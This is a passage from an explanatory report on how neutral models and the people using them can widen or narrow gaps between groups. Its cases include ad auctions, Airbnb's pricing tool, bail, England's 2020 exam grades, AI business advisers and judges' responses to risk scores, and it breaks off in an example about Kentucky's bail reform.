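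This is compatible with the finding that better information would narrow the gap in mortgage approvals. The warning is about applying better methods to existing records, whereas Blattner and Nelson simulated better information about the applicants whose existing scores are least precise. In their tests, new methods left the difference in precision almost unchanged, so a lender that installs a more powerful model has no reason to expect it to narrow the approval gap.

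## When the same output has different consequences for different groups

Even if a model predicts the right quantity, is equally precise for everyone, and serves groups with the same base rate, outcomes can become unequal after it produces its output. This is because people differ in how much it costs to reach them, whether they use the output, and what they can do with it.

### Women's attention costs more

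In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook ad in 191 countries for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The ad had a simple picture and the words "Information about STEM careers". The campaign's instructions were neutral, targeting men and women over 18 alike in every country and offering the same maximum price per click for both. Even so, men saw the ad about 2.53 million times and women about 1.98 million times, a difference of 28%. The gap in the number of people reached was probably wider, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men did.

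Facebook holds an auction each time a user loads a page. The winner depends on how much each advertiser will pay for a click and on the platform's estimate of how likely the user is to click. The careers site began by offering at most 20 cents. If a clothing shop offers 15 cents for a man's click and 25 cents for a woman's, and both ads are equally likely to attract a click, the careers site will outbid the shop for men but not for women, even if neither advertiser has any view about who should become an engineer.

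To check whether women were more expensive to advertise to, the researchers collected Facebook's recommended bids for each age group and sex. The mean recommended bid was 45 cents, and bids for women were about 5 cents higher on average than bids for men. The last column of the table gives their estimate of this premium by age.

| Age | Views by men | Views by women | Extra views by men | Extra recommended bid for women |
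|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 1 cent |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 12 cents |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 10 cents |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 3 cents |
| 55 and over | 401,925 | 329,924 | 22% | 8 cents |

The premium was largest at ages 25 to 44, where the gap in views was also large. But the premium and the gap don't match closely across all ages. Women aged 45 to 54 cost only slightly more to reach than men but saw the ad much less, and several of the premiums are imprecise estimates. The site paid the same average price for men's and women's clicks, about 12 cents. That is compatible with the explanation, because a site with one maximum bid for everyone wins only the auctions priced within that bid.

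Women clicked on 0.167% of the ads they saw and men on 0.131%, so the result probably wasn't due to Facebook learning that women ignored such ads. Women also weren't scarce on the platform. They made up 54% of its American users and were more active than men. Facebook counted 33 million American women with an interest in science or engineering, compared with 26 million men.

Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether the system had learned local prejudice about women's work. They compared countries by women's employment, girls' primary and secondary schooling, a World Bank index of sex equality, and national income. None of these had a statistically detectable relation to the gap in people reached. This test is weaker than the one on clicks because the World Bank had figures on women's employment for only 80 countries and an equality score for only 42, and the researchers grouped countries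 without data with the low scorers. When they counted views instead of people, two of the five measures did show a relation. The gap was wider where more women worked and narrower where more girls attended secondary school, which does not fit a simple explanation based on prejudice.

Facebook may instead have aimed for equal numbers of clicks from each group, and so showed the ad less to women because they clicked more readily. Lambrecht and Tucker dismissed this explanation because clicks varied widely across age groups. But their data do not fully rule it out, since men clicked 3,570 times and women 3,507 times. They had no evidence of such a policy and could not see inside Facebook's system. They call their evidence about other advertisers' bids suggestive.

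Shops may pay more to advertise to young women because it is profitable. At an online retailer that sold household and fashion goods, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket, and the difference was largest among younger customers.

Similar American campaigns on three other platforms also reached more men. Google showed the ad 38,000 times to men and 26,817 to women, and Twitter showed it 66,243 times to men and 52,363 to women. Instagram showed it 9,595 times to men and 1,560 to women, but men clicked more often there, so predicted clicks may have contributed to the gap. *Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) showed that Facebook's delivery of job ads also varied with the ads' content, even when the targeting was neutral. Prices are therefore one of several causes of skewed delivery.

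The site could have corrected the imbalance by running separate campaigns for men and women. When the researchers tried this, Facebook rejected the ad because its anti-discrimination rules barred employment advertisers from excluding either sex. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that publishing the platform's code would not have revealed the problem, since a reader would have found only a program that kept advertisers' costs low.

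### A pricing tool that Black hosts used less

Airbnb's Smart Pricing tool had the potential to narrow a racial gap. According to *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020), the company introduced it in November 2015 to set hosts' nightly prices automatically, within limits each host chose. A machine-learning model estimated the best price from local supply and demand. *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (Zhang, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) found that the host's race did not affect the recommended prices.

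*Can an AI Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2021) followed 9,396 randomly selected properties, mainly in seven large American cities, from July 2015 to August 2017. Hosts turned the tool on for 2,118 of them. The researchers inferred hosts' race from profile photos and compared how revenue changed for hosts who adopted the tool and those who didn't. Because hosts chose whether to adopt it, the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

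Before Airbnb introduced its pricing algorithm, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with comparable properties and locations. Both groups charged similar prices, but demand for Black hosts' properties was 20% lower, which the researchers attribute to bias among guests. Among hosts who adopted the algorithm, prices fell by 5.7% on average and revenue rose by 8.6%. Black adopters gained $13.92 a day and white adopters $5.22, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *Racial revenue gap narrowed with AirBnb pricing algorithm*. The gap among adopters therefore fell by $8.70, or about 71%, to $3.46.

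In *Can AI address racial disparity in pricing?*, Mehta explains that a similar price cut helped Black hosts more because guests' demand for their properties responded more strongly to price. As an invented example, suppose a white host and a Black host both charge $100 and fill 15 and 12 nights a month, respectively. Both cut the price to $94, and their bookings rise to 17 and 15 nights. The white host's monthly revenue rises from $1,500 to $1,598, and the Black host's from $1,200 to $1,410. The same output, a $94 price, reduces the revenue gap from $300 to $188. An even lower price might be better for the Black host, but a race-blind model trained mostly on white hosts' bookings would not find it.

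Black hosts were 41% less likely than white hosts to adopt the tool, and Zhang and colleagues report that the gap across all hosts grew as a result. The trade publication ShortTermRentalz puts the gap at $14.30 after the tool's introduction. Tech Brew's *How Airbnb failed its own anti-discrimination team* (2021) puts it at $19.80 before and $23.70 after, a similar proportional rise of about a fifth.

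Uptake and gains combine in a simple way if the tool affects only the hosts who use it:

gap after = gap before + (white uptake × white gain) − (Black uptake × Black gain)

About 23% of the hosts in the study adopted the tool. If white hosts adopted it at that rate, about 13.6% of Black hosts did.

| | White hosts | Black hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per adopter | $5.22 | $13.92 |
| Share who adopt (estimated) | 23% | 13.6% |
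| Average gain across all hosts | $1.20 | $1.89 |

On these figures, the overall gap falls from $12.16 to $11.47. With equal uptake it would have fallen to $10.16, so uneven uptake removes about two-thirds of the possible improvement. The gap would widen only if Black hosts were at least 62% less likely to adopt.

Something else must therefore explain the reported widening. Adopters who cut their prices may have taken bookings from hosts who did not adopt the tool, and Black hosts were less likely to adopt it. But if every non-adopter lost the same amount, each would have to lose about $30 a day to produce a gap of $14.30, which is hard to believe when adopters gained between $5 and $14. Black non-adopters may have lost more than white ones, or the gap may have grown for reasons unrelated to the tool. The study is good evidence that low uptake limited the benefit to Black hosts, but much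 weaker evidence that it made them worse off as a group.

Uptake also varied among Black hosts. Mehta reports that it was lowest among those in the top quarter by socioeconomic status, who would not have earned more by adopting the tool. Hosts in the other three quarters would have gained, so he recommends promoting it to them. Airbnb told Tech Brew that it had built Smart Pricing partly to reduce the racial earnings gap, but the company had not tracked whether the tool did so.

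### Bail and the ability to pay

Some hosts in the Airbnb case did not use a tool that would have helped them, but a defendant who cannot afford bail has no such choice. Many American courts release a defendant before trial only in exchange for money, which they return if the defendant comes back for trial. Defendants who do not have the full amount can usually pay a bail bond company a non-refundable fee, typically 10% of the bail, to guarantee it.

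Some courts set bail from a schedule, a table that lists an amount for each charge and sometimes adjusts it for past convictions. A schedule is a very simple model, and it is neutral in that it ignores race, sex and income. Suppose it sets bail at $5,000 for three people on the same charge. The first has savings of $5,000, pays the court and later gets the money back. The second has $600 and pays a bond company $500, which is not refunded. The third has $200 and stays in jail.

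If one group has less savings than another, a larger share of its members will be detained because they can't pay bail. Suppose every defendant poses the same risk and is given $500 bail, which 70% of group A and 40% of group B can raise. Then 30% of A and 60% of B stay in jail. A more accurate risk score would not change this gap. Courts could reduce it by setting bail according to what each defendant can afford, which means different amounts for people who pose the same risk, or by not requiring money at all.

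In 2016 police in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, arrested Maranda ODonnell, a single mother, for driving with an invalid licence. The county's bail schedule put her bail at $2,500, which she could not pay, and she sued the county. In 2018 a federal appeals court considering the case imagined two people with the same charge, record and circumstances, except that one was rich and the other poor. Under the county's practice both would almost certainly get the same bail, and only the rich one would go home. The court concluded that the poor one would be more likely to plead guilty and to get a longer sentence. It later overruled this decision on procedural grounds.

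Research on the same county supports that conclusion. In *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (2017), Paul Heaton, Sandra Mayson and Megan Stevenson examined hundreds of thousands of minor criminal cases. Detained defendants were 25% more likely to plead guilty than similar defendants who went free, and 43% more likely to get a jail sentence. Judges may have set higher bail for people who were more obviously guilty, so the researchers also compared defendants by the day of their bail hearing. Those with hearings shortly before the weekend found it easier to raise the money. This comparison also indicated that detention itself led to more convictions. Judges can add to the inequality by following a risk tool's bail recommendation for some defendants and ignoring it for others, but the Harris County pattern could occur even if they didn't.

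### Small classes and the 2020 exam grades

England cancelled its school-leaving exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Its exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. The predictions were much higher than the previous year's results, so Ofqual used a formula to bring them down. For each school and subject, the formula took the grades of recent years, adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in the teachers' rank order. An outstanding pupil at a school with no recent top grades in the subject therefore had little chance of getting one.

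The formula needed enough past results to produce sensible grades. When a school had about five or fewer pupils in a subject, Ofqual used the teachers' predictions alone. It mixed the two methods for groups of up to about 15, and relied on the formula for larger groups. The rule was a reasonable statistical precaution and was the same for every school, but private schools more often have small classes, so more of their pupils kept their teachers' generous predictions. Across the country, the formula lowered about 39% of teachers' predictions.

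Ofqual compared the new grades with those of previous years by sex, ethnicity and social background, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. However, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019 in private schools, to 48.6%. It rose by 2.0 points in comprehensive schools, to 21.8%, and by only 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges, where classes tend to be large.

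The contrast between 4.7 and 2.0 points, which newspapers widely quoted, is a poor measure of the small-class rule's effect because private schools started from a much higher share of top grades. In proportional terms, both increases were about a tenth. The colleges' result is better evidence, though it may also have other causes. A direct measure would compare small and large classes within each type of school. The government abandoned the formula four days after publishing the results and gave every pupil the higher of the two grades.

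### Who gains from AI assistants

General-purpose AI assistants give advice and write drafts on almost any subject. As with Smart Pricing, whether they narrow or widen gaps between groups depends on who uses them and how much each user gains.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a randomized trial that gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya access to a business adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The published version of the study reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

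The two sets of owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they apparently differed in which advice they put into practice. In a hypothetical case, an adviser suggests lower prices, more advertising and a new supplier. A shopkeeper who knows that her customers come for quality will ignore the suggestion to lower prices, whereas one who doesn't know this may cut them and lose money on every sale. Equally good advice can therefore help one owner and harm another. The difference between the two sets of owners is better established than the effect on either. In an earlier draft, Otis and colleagues estimated the weaker owners' loss at about 8%.

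Other studies found instead that AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. In an experiment that Noy and Zhang published in 2023, 453 professionals did short writing tasks. ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40%, raised the quality by 18%, and narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker writers.

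The main difference seems to be how much judgement a person needs to turn the output into a result. A support agent can send a suggested reply almost unchanged and soon see from the customer's response whether it worked. The assistant in that study was also trained on the firm's own conversations, so it could pass on the habits of the best agents, who had less to learn from it. A business owner has to choose among suggestions, adapt them and spend money on them, and may wait months to find out whether the choice was right. Output that is close to a finished piece of work can make up for skill that weaker users lack, but they still need skill to choose from a list of options.

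This explanation comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways. The support agents were employees with a narrow job, while the Kenyans ran their own firms, and profit depends on much more than the quality of one task. One could test the explanation by giving the same people both kinds of help. All these experiments also used models that newer ones have surpassed. Better advice should make a poor choice less harmful, but nobody can infer from the Kenyan trial how much of the gap would remain.

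Uptake has been uneven too. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations for *The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities among Workers* (2025). Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work, and users already earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT existed. Many workers said that employers' restrictions or a lack of training hindered their use of it. A tool that helps weaker workers most can therefore fail to narrow a pay gap if those workers don't use it.

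Gaps in AI use can close quickly. OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, classified users by first name. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, most had typically male names, but by the middle of 2025 slightly more than half had typically female ones. These figures cover both personal and professional use, so they do not show that the gap at work has closed. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that the gap between richer and poorer countries had widened between the first and second halves of 2025. By its estimate, 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of the year, compared with 14.1% in poorer ones.

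## How people change a model's effect when they act on it

A judge, doctor or loan officer who uses a model usually sees its output and then makes the final decision, an arrangement called a *human-in-the-loop decision*. An *override* is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. Overrides can widen or narrow a gap between groups even when the person deciding treats both groups the same.

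In the two-group example used to explain base rates, each group has 1,000 people, and the model gives a high rating to 600 people in group A and 200 in group B. The table shows what happens when officials detain everyone with a high rating, and what happens when they also detain some people with a low rating.

| What officials do | Detained in A | Detained in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the ratings | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
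| Also detain 10% of low-rated people in both groups | 64% | 28% | 36 points |
| Also detain 30% of low-rated people in A and 10% in B | 72% | 28% | 44 points |

The model is identical in all three rows. In the second row the gap narrows because B has twice as many low-rated people as A, so the court detains twice as many of them when it overrides low ratings at the same rate in both groups. Nobody in A benefits, and the court detains 120 more people than in the first row, 96 of whom would not have offended.

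As long as officials treat people with the same rating alike, whichever group they belong to,

gap = (A's share rated high − B's share rated high) × (detention rate for high ratings − detention rate for low ratings)

In the second row, this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.36. The gap gets closer to 40 points as officials follow the model more closely.

If officials treat the groups differently, the gap can widen or narrow. In this example, detaining low-rated people widens it beyond 40 points only if officials detain them at more than twice the rate in A as in B. If they detain 15% of low-rated people in A and 10% in B, the gap is 38 points, narrower than the model's own gap even though officials are harsher on A. A researcher who wants to know whether officials treat the groups equally therefore has to compare people with the same score.

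### Following the score more for one group

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether people respond to a score in the same way regardless of whom it describes. They recruited 554 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each one, if released, would miss court or be arrested before trial. The profiles gave the defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record. Just over half of the participants also saw a score from a risk model that Green and Chen had trained on past cases. The model was well calibrated and did not use race or sex. Participants earned more for accurate estimates.

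For each defendant, the researchers compared the average estimate by people who had not seen the score (c), the average estimate by people who had (t), and the score itself (r). They defined the score's influence as

influence = (t − c)/(r − c)

If the score is 60%, people who don't see it estimate 40%, and people who do see it estimate 52%, the score's influence is 12/20, or 0.6. Influence is zero when people ignore the score and one when they adopt it.

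The score's average influence was 0.61. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, its influence was almost the same for Black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. The 95% confidence interval for this difference ran from 0.02 to 0.25, so the true difference could be small. These higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

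Participants who saw the score also went above it more often for Black defendants than for white ones (30% of the time versus 22%) and below it less often (29% versus 37%). But after Green and Chen adjusted for defendants' other characteristics, they detected no relation between race and these departures from the score. Participants went higher for defendants who were young, had a violent charge or had a longer record of arrests, convictions and missed court dates. The model had already taken all of these into account, so participants were counting them twice. Black defendants had longer records on average, so double-counting raised their estimated risk more. People can make this mistake without thinking about race, and no audit of the model would detect it.

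The score did, however, improve participants' accuracy by about the same proportion for both races, and it reduced their overall false positive rate from 17.7% to 14.8%. With the score, the false positive rate was still 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants, but different base rates would produce some gap even if everyone used the score perfectly. Green and Chen therefore found a modest distortion alongside a general improvement. The distortion was in estimates of risk, since participants did not decide whether to detain anyone.

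### Giving risk more weight

A court deciding bail has to consider the defendant's liberty, job and family as well as the risk. Seeing a risk score may lead the court to give the other factors less weight, which can widen the gap between groups even if officials never distinguish between them. Suppose officials in the two-group example can already tell high-risk from low-risk people. Without scores, they detain 70% of high-risk people and 30% of low-risk people. With scores, they give risk more weight and detain 90% and 10%. The share of all 2,000 people who are detained falls from 46% to 42%, but the gap between the detention rates of A and B doubles from 16 to 32 percentage points.

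In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether scores have this effect. Of their 2,140 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, 1,040 dealt with bail and 1,100 with government loans for home improvements. A score could make people more likely to detain a defendant either by making him seem riskier or by making them less willing to release anyone at that level of risk. Asking participants to estimate the risk before deciding would separate these effects, but it would also prompt everyone to think about risk, including those who saw no score. Green and Chen therefore assigned about a quarter of participants only to estimate risk and the rest only to decide. They approximated the risk that deciders perceived in each defendant with the average estimate from people who had seen the same information.

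Scores made bail decisions depend more steeply on perceived risk. The table shows the chance of detention calculated from the researchers' statistical model.

| Perceived risk | Chance of detention without a score | Chance of detention with a score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 22% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% |

Overall, scores reduced the detention rate from 44.5% to 42.1%. It fell from 38.7% to 35.9% for white defendants and from 47.7% to 45.5% for Black defendants. Green and Chen report that the racial gap grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points. Their averages for each race imply a smaller increase, from 9.0 to 9.6, so they may have weighted defendants differently in the two calculations.

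Green and Chen then used simulations to isolate the effect of giving risk more weight. If scores had changed only people's estimates of risk, the racial gap in detention would have been 5.6 points. With the change in weight as well, it was 7.5 points. The change in weight also reduced detention, by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, and lowered the false positive rate from 27.4% to 24.2%. Someone who mainly wants fewer people in jail could reasonably call this an improvement, but Green and Chen object that it shifts policy towards preventing risk without any debate. Participants did not seem to notice that they were giving risk more weight, since those who had seen scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

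In the loans setting, the scores reduced the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. But the rejection rate barely changed, from 22.1% to 23.1%, because participants became more cautious at every level of risk. In the simulations, the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9% without this extra caution. The loan data did not include race, so the experiment shows a loss of aid but cannot show whether that loss differed by race. Governments offer such loans to people with low incomes, however, and those applicants would presumably lose most if officials became more cautious.

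The steeper relation between risk and detention may have another explanation. People who see no score may disagree widely about a defendant's risk. Averaging their estimates hides this disagreement and makes their decisions look less sensitive to risk than they are. A score would bring their estimates closer together, which would steepen the curve even if nobody gave risk more weight. Green and Chen say their data rule out a related explanation, that scores merely made people more confident. The loans result is also hard to explain by reduced disagreement, which should have lowered the chance of rejection for applicants with a perceived risk of 30%. Their chance of rejection instead rose from 8.7% to 18.8%.

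### The same score for a poor and an affluent defendant

When sentencing, judges consider both how much a defendant is to blame for the crime and how likely they are to commit another. Poverty can make a defendant seem less to blame but more likely to reoffend. This may explain the results of an experiment in which Skeem and colleagues gave 340 judges a drug case with either a relatively poor or a relatively affluent defendant. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* reports the probability that judges would choose jail or prison in each version.

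| | Poor defendant | Affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Judges were 13.7 percentage points less likely to incarcerate the poor defendant than the wealthier one when they had no risk information, but 16.8 points more likely when they had it. The two gaps are similar in size, so a researcher who ignored their direction would have missed a swing of 30.5 points. If about 85 judges saw each version, the margin of error on that swing is roughly ±21 points. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

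Skeem and colleagues suggest that judges who saw no score treated poverty as a hardship that partly excused the crime, and that seeing the score led judges to think about reoffending instead. That shift alone would not explain why the gap reversed. Both defendants had the same risk information, so moving attention from blame to risk should only have shrunk the gap towards zero. Judges probably also took the poor defendant to be riskier than the affluent one despite the identical score. The experiment cannot separate these effects because, as Green and Chen point out, it only compared sentences given with and without the risk information. Green and Chen make the same point about an earlier experiment with 83 law students, in which a risk assessment raised the sentence for a high-risk defendant and lowered it for a low-risk one.

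### Filling in what the score leaves out

Developers often leave race or sex out of a model so that it cannot treat groups differently. An official who can see the person may then guess how race or sex should change the model's prediction. American "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants whether they have a criminal record, caused a similar problem. According to research that Green and Chen cite, these policies increased racial discrimination because employers who could not see applicants' records relied on stereotypes and overestimated how many Black applicants had a criminal record.

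*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show when leaving group membership out of a prediction backfires. In an invented example, a recruiter has to estimate how applicants would do on a typing test. Younger applicants average 52 points and older ones 48, but the recruiter's *prior*, her belief before she sees any prediction, is that the averages are 60 and 40. She expects a gap of 20 points (δ), while the true gap is 4 (Δ).

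A developer has past test results, split evenly between the two age groups, and can offer the recruiter one of two predictions. The group-blind prediction is the average for all applicants, which is 50. The group-aware prediction is the average for the applicant's own age group, which is either 52 or 48.

The group-blind figure gives the recruiter no reason to change her mind, because 60 and 40 also average 50. Even if it had been 55, she would have raised both of her estimates by the same amount and kept the gap at 20. The group-aware figures do conflict with her belief, so she moves towards them:

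gap in her estimates = (1 − w) × δ + w × Δ

The weight w, which lies between zero and one, measures how much she relies on the data:

w = (n/2)τ²/(σ² + (n/2)τ²)

Here n is the number of past results, σ² is the variance of individual results around their group's average, and τ² is larger when she is less sure of her prior. She therefore relies more on the data when there are more results and when she is less sure of her prior. If w is 0.75, she estimates 54 for younger applicants and 46 for older ones, a gap of 8.

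| | Group-blind prediction | Group-aware prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses the prediction automatically | Gap of 0 | Gap of 4 |
| Biased recruiter sees the prediction and decides | Gap of 20 | Gap of 8 |

Leaving age out of the prediction closes the gap when no person is involved. When the recruiter decides, leaving it out results in a gap of 20 points, which is 12 points wider than with the group-aware prediction. Her gap would also be 20 points with no prediction at all, so the group-blind prediction does not make her more biased.

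Gillis and colleagues prove that this reversal holds under fairly general conditions. If a decision-maker believes the gap is larger than it is, then with enough data on each group, a group-aware prediction will almost certainly lead to a smaller gap than a group-blind one. When there is a real difference between the groups, the group-aware prediction also makes her estimates more accurate. The exception is a decision-maker so certain of her belief that no evidence can change it.

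The proof assumes the decision-maker is mistaken but wants to be accurate. A recruiter who simply disliked older people would have no reason to act differently after learning the averages. The proof also assumes the data are sound. If older applicants had taken the past tests on unfamiliar keyboards, the group averages would understate their ability, and a recruiter who trusted those averages would form a new mistaken belief about them.

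To test the idea, Gillis and colleagues recruited 1,241 people online, who made 14,248 guesses about how others had done on a six-question maths test. The test-takers came from an earlier study of 207 men and 189 women. Participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, along with an average score for other test-takers, and earned more for accurate guesses. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six versions of this average. It covered everyone, people in the test-taker's age range, or people who also had the same education, and in each case it either combined the sexes or included only the test-taker's own.

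When the averages combined the sexes, participants guessed that women had done worse than men overall, although women had done better. When the averages were separate for each sex, the difference between guesses for women and men was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The profiles in these comparisons are weighted to match the mix of age and education among the actual test-takers.

This only partly fits the theory. When Gillis and colleagues compared women and men of the same age and education, participants who saw combined averages rated the sexes about equally. Those who saw averages by sex rated women higher, which widened the gap but brought it closer to the truth. Participants had apparently misjudged how education and age relate to maths scores for each sex, and they did not hold the prejudice against otherwise similar women that the theorem requires. The results, which the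 researchers call preliminary, support the step in which people move towards the group averages they see, but do not show that this narrows gaps between otherwise similar people.

### Deferring to a recommendation

An official who releases someone against a model's advice may have to answer for it if that person commits a crime. Following the advice is safer because the official can cite it as the reason for the decision. Green and Chen discuss an argument by Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies automation, that automated aids can create a "moral buffer" between people and the effects of their decisions. People may then feel less responsible because the machine seems to be in charge.

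When officials defer to a model, the gap in their decisions moves closer to the gap in its ratings. Suppose officials in the two-group example would, on their own judgement, release a quarter of the high-rated people in each group. The gap would be 30 points, but if fear of blame stops them from releasing these people, it returns to 40. Deference can also reduce the effect of officials' prejudice. If officials would detain everyone rated high, plus 30% of low-rated people in A and 10% in B, the gap would be 44 points. Following the ratings would narrow it to 40.

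Deferring is sensible when the model predicts better than the person does. Of the 156 participants who described their strategy in Green and Chen's first experiment, ten said they had followed the score completely, and those ten, as a group, made the most accurate estimates. But in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) found that participants also deferred to worthless advice. The researchers asked 48 non-expert Americans to grant or deny parole. They built the candidates' profiles from the Broward County records behind the COMPAS dispute, matching criminal histories across race and sex. Half of the candidates had reoffended. The supposed AI recommended parole equally often for candidates who had reoffended and for those who had not, so its advice carried no information. A participant who ignored it would have agreed with it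 about half the time, but on average participants agreed 59% of the time.

The experiment mainly tested whether people decide more fairly if they see how biased an AI is. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers generated the charts at random. They calculated how far each participant's accuracy and rate of denying parole differed between Black and white candidates, ignoring the direction of the difference. The last column of the table, which is not from the study, shows the average accuracy gap that luck alone would produce for an unbiased participant who is right 60% of the time, which is about how accurate participants were.

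| | Decisions | Accuracy gap by race | Denial gap by race | Accuracy gap from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 27.1 points | 27 points |
| With a recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 18.8 points | 19 points |
| With a recommendation and a chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14.4 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts reduced bias. But someone who judges only four Black and four white candidates will often be right about more of one group than the other by luck, and a measure that ignores direction counts every such difference as bias. With more decisions, luck evens out and the measured gap shrinks. Luck would produce accuracy gaps at least as large as those observed, and denial gaps of about the observed size. Daish and colleagues say that in a simulation they ran beforehand, differences in the number of decisions had no significant effect,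 but the figures in the table suggest otherwise.

They also report that the average share of denials that were correct rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 63% with the charts. The 45% cannot be the share for all denials pooled, because more than half of the denials must be correct when half of the candidates have reoffended and 60% of all decisions are correct. The low average may come from participants who denied parole to very few people. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that participants were already biased or that the charts helped. Repeating it with the same number of decisions in each condition would be a fairer test.

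### How far the results carry over to officials

Of these experiments, only the one by Skeem and colleagues used practising judges. Green and Chen argue that laypeople are still a reasonable guide to how judges behave. They cite research in which judges showed cognitive and racial biases much like those of laypeople. They also cite research in which financial professionals were more susceptible than laypeople to loss aversion and to the way a choice was presented. They say their own results resemble findings from the records of real judges.

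However, in a survey that Green and Chen cite, fewer than 10% of judges believed that a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could, so an average influence of 0.61 is probably too high for a courtroom. Judges who rely less on scores have more opportunity to override them selectively, and they see a defendant's face and name, whereas participants saw only a word for race. Green and Chen suggest that this could make racial differences larger in court than in their experiment.

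Skeem and colleagues chose a written case in which a judge could give either probation or prison, because irrelevant characteristics are most likely to matter in such borderline cases. They warn that the effect may be weaker in real courtrooms, where judges have more information, and that it may not extend to other offences or to low-risk defendants. But a written case lets researchers show the same defendant with and without a score, which they cannot do in a real case. These experiments are therefore better at showing that a mechanism exists than at measuring how much it matters.

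Officials also use scores for years and may develop habits that a short experiment would miss. Participants in Green and Chen's first experiment made 25 estimates in about 20 minutes. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If officials elsewhere do the same, a model will affect a group most when many of its members have very high or very low scores, and an experiment that uses only a medium-risk defendant could misjudge the model's effect.

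## What happened when courts adopted risk scores

Court records show what happened after judges had used risk scores for months or years. Unlike experiments with written cases, they never contain the same case decided both with and without a score, so researchers compare groups of cases separated by a change in the law, a cut-off in the scores or random assignment.

### Kentucky's 2011 bail law

In Kentucky, judges usually set bail by telephone. Within 24 hours of a person's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer, who works for the court, calls a judge and describes the case, and the judge decides within a few minutes. In 2011 the officer also filled in a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions to predict whether the defendant, if released, would miss court or be rearrested. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, having no verified local address added two, and a previous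 felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The checklist was neutral in the sense that it did not ask about race.

In June 2011 a new Kentucky law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had waived money bail in only 32% of cases. The decision matters especially in Kentucky because the state bans bail bond companies, so defendants have to find the full amount. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested there in 2018 who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

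Megan Stevenson was the first to study the reform, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges considerably changed the bail they set, but the share of defendants released from jail rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Across the state, white defendants gained more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties changed their practice most. Within a county, both groups gained about equally.

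An invented example shows how this can happen. Two counties each waive money bail for 30% of defendants, regardless of race. After a reform, judges become much more lenient in the rural county and slightly more lenient in the city. Judges in both places still treat the races identically.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Money bail waived before | Money bail waived after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
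| Rural county | 900 | 100 | 30% | 50% |
| City | 600 | 400 | 30% | 35% |

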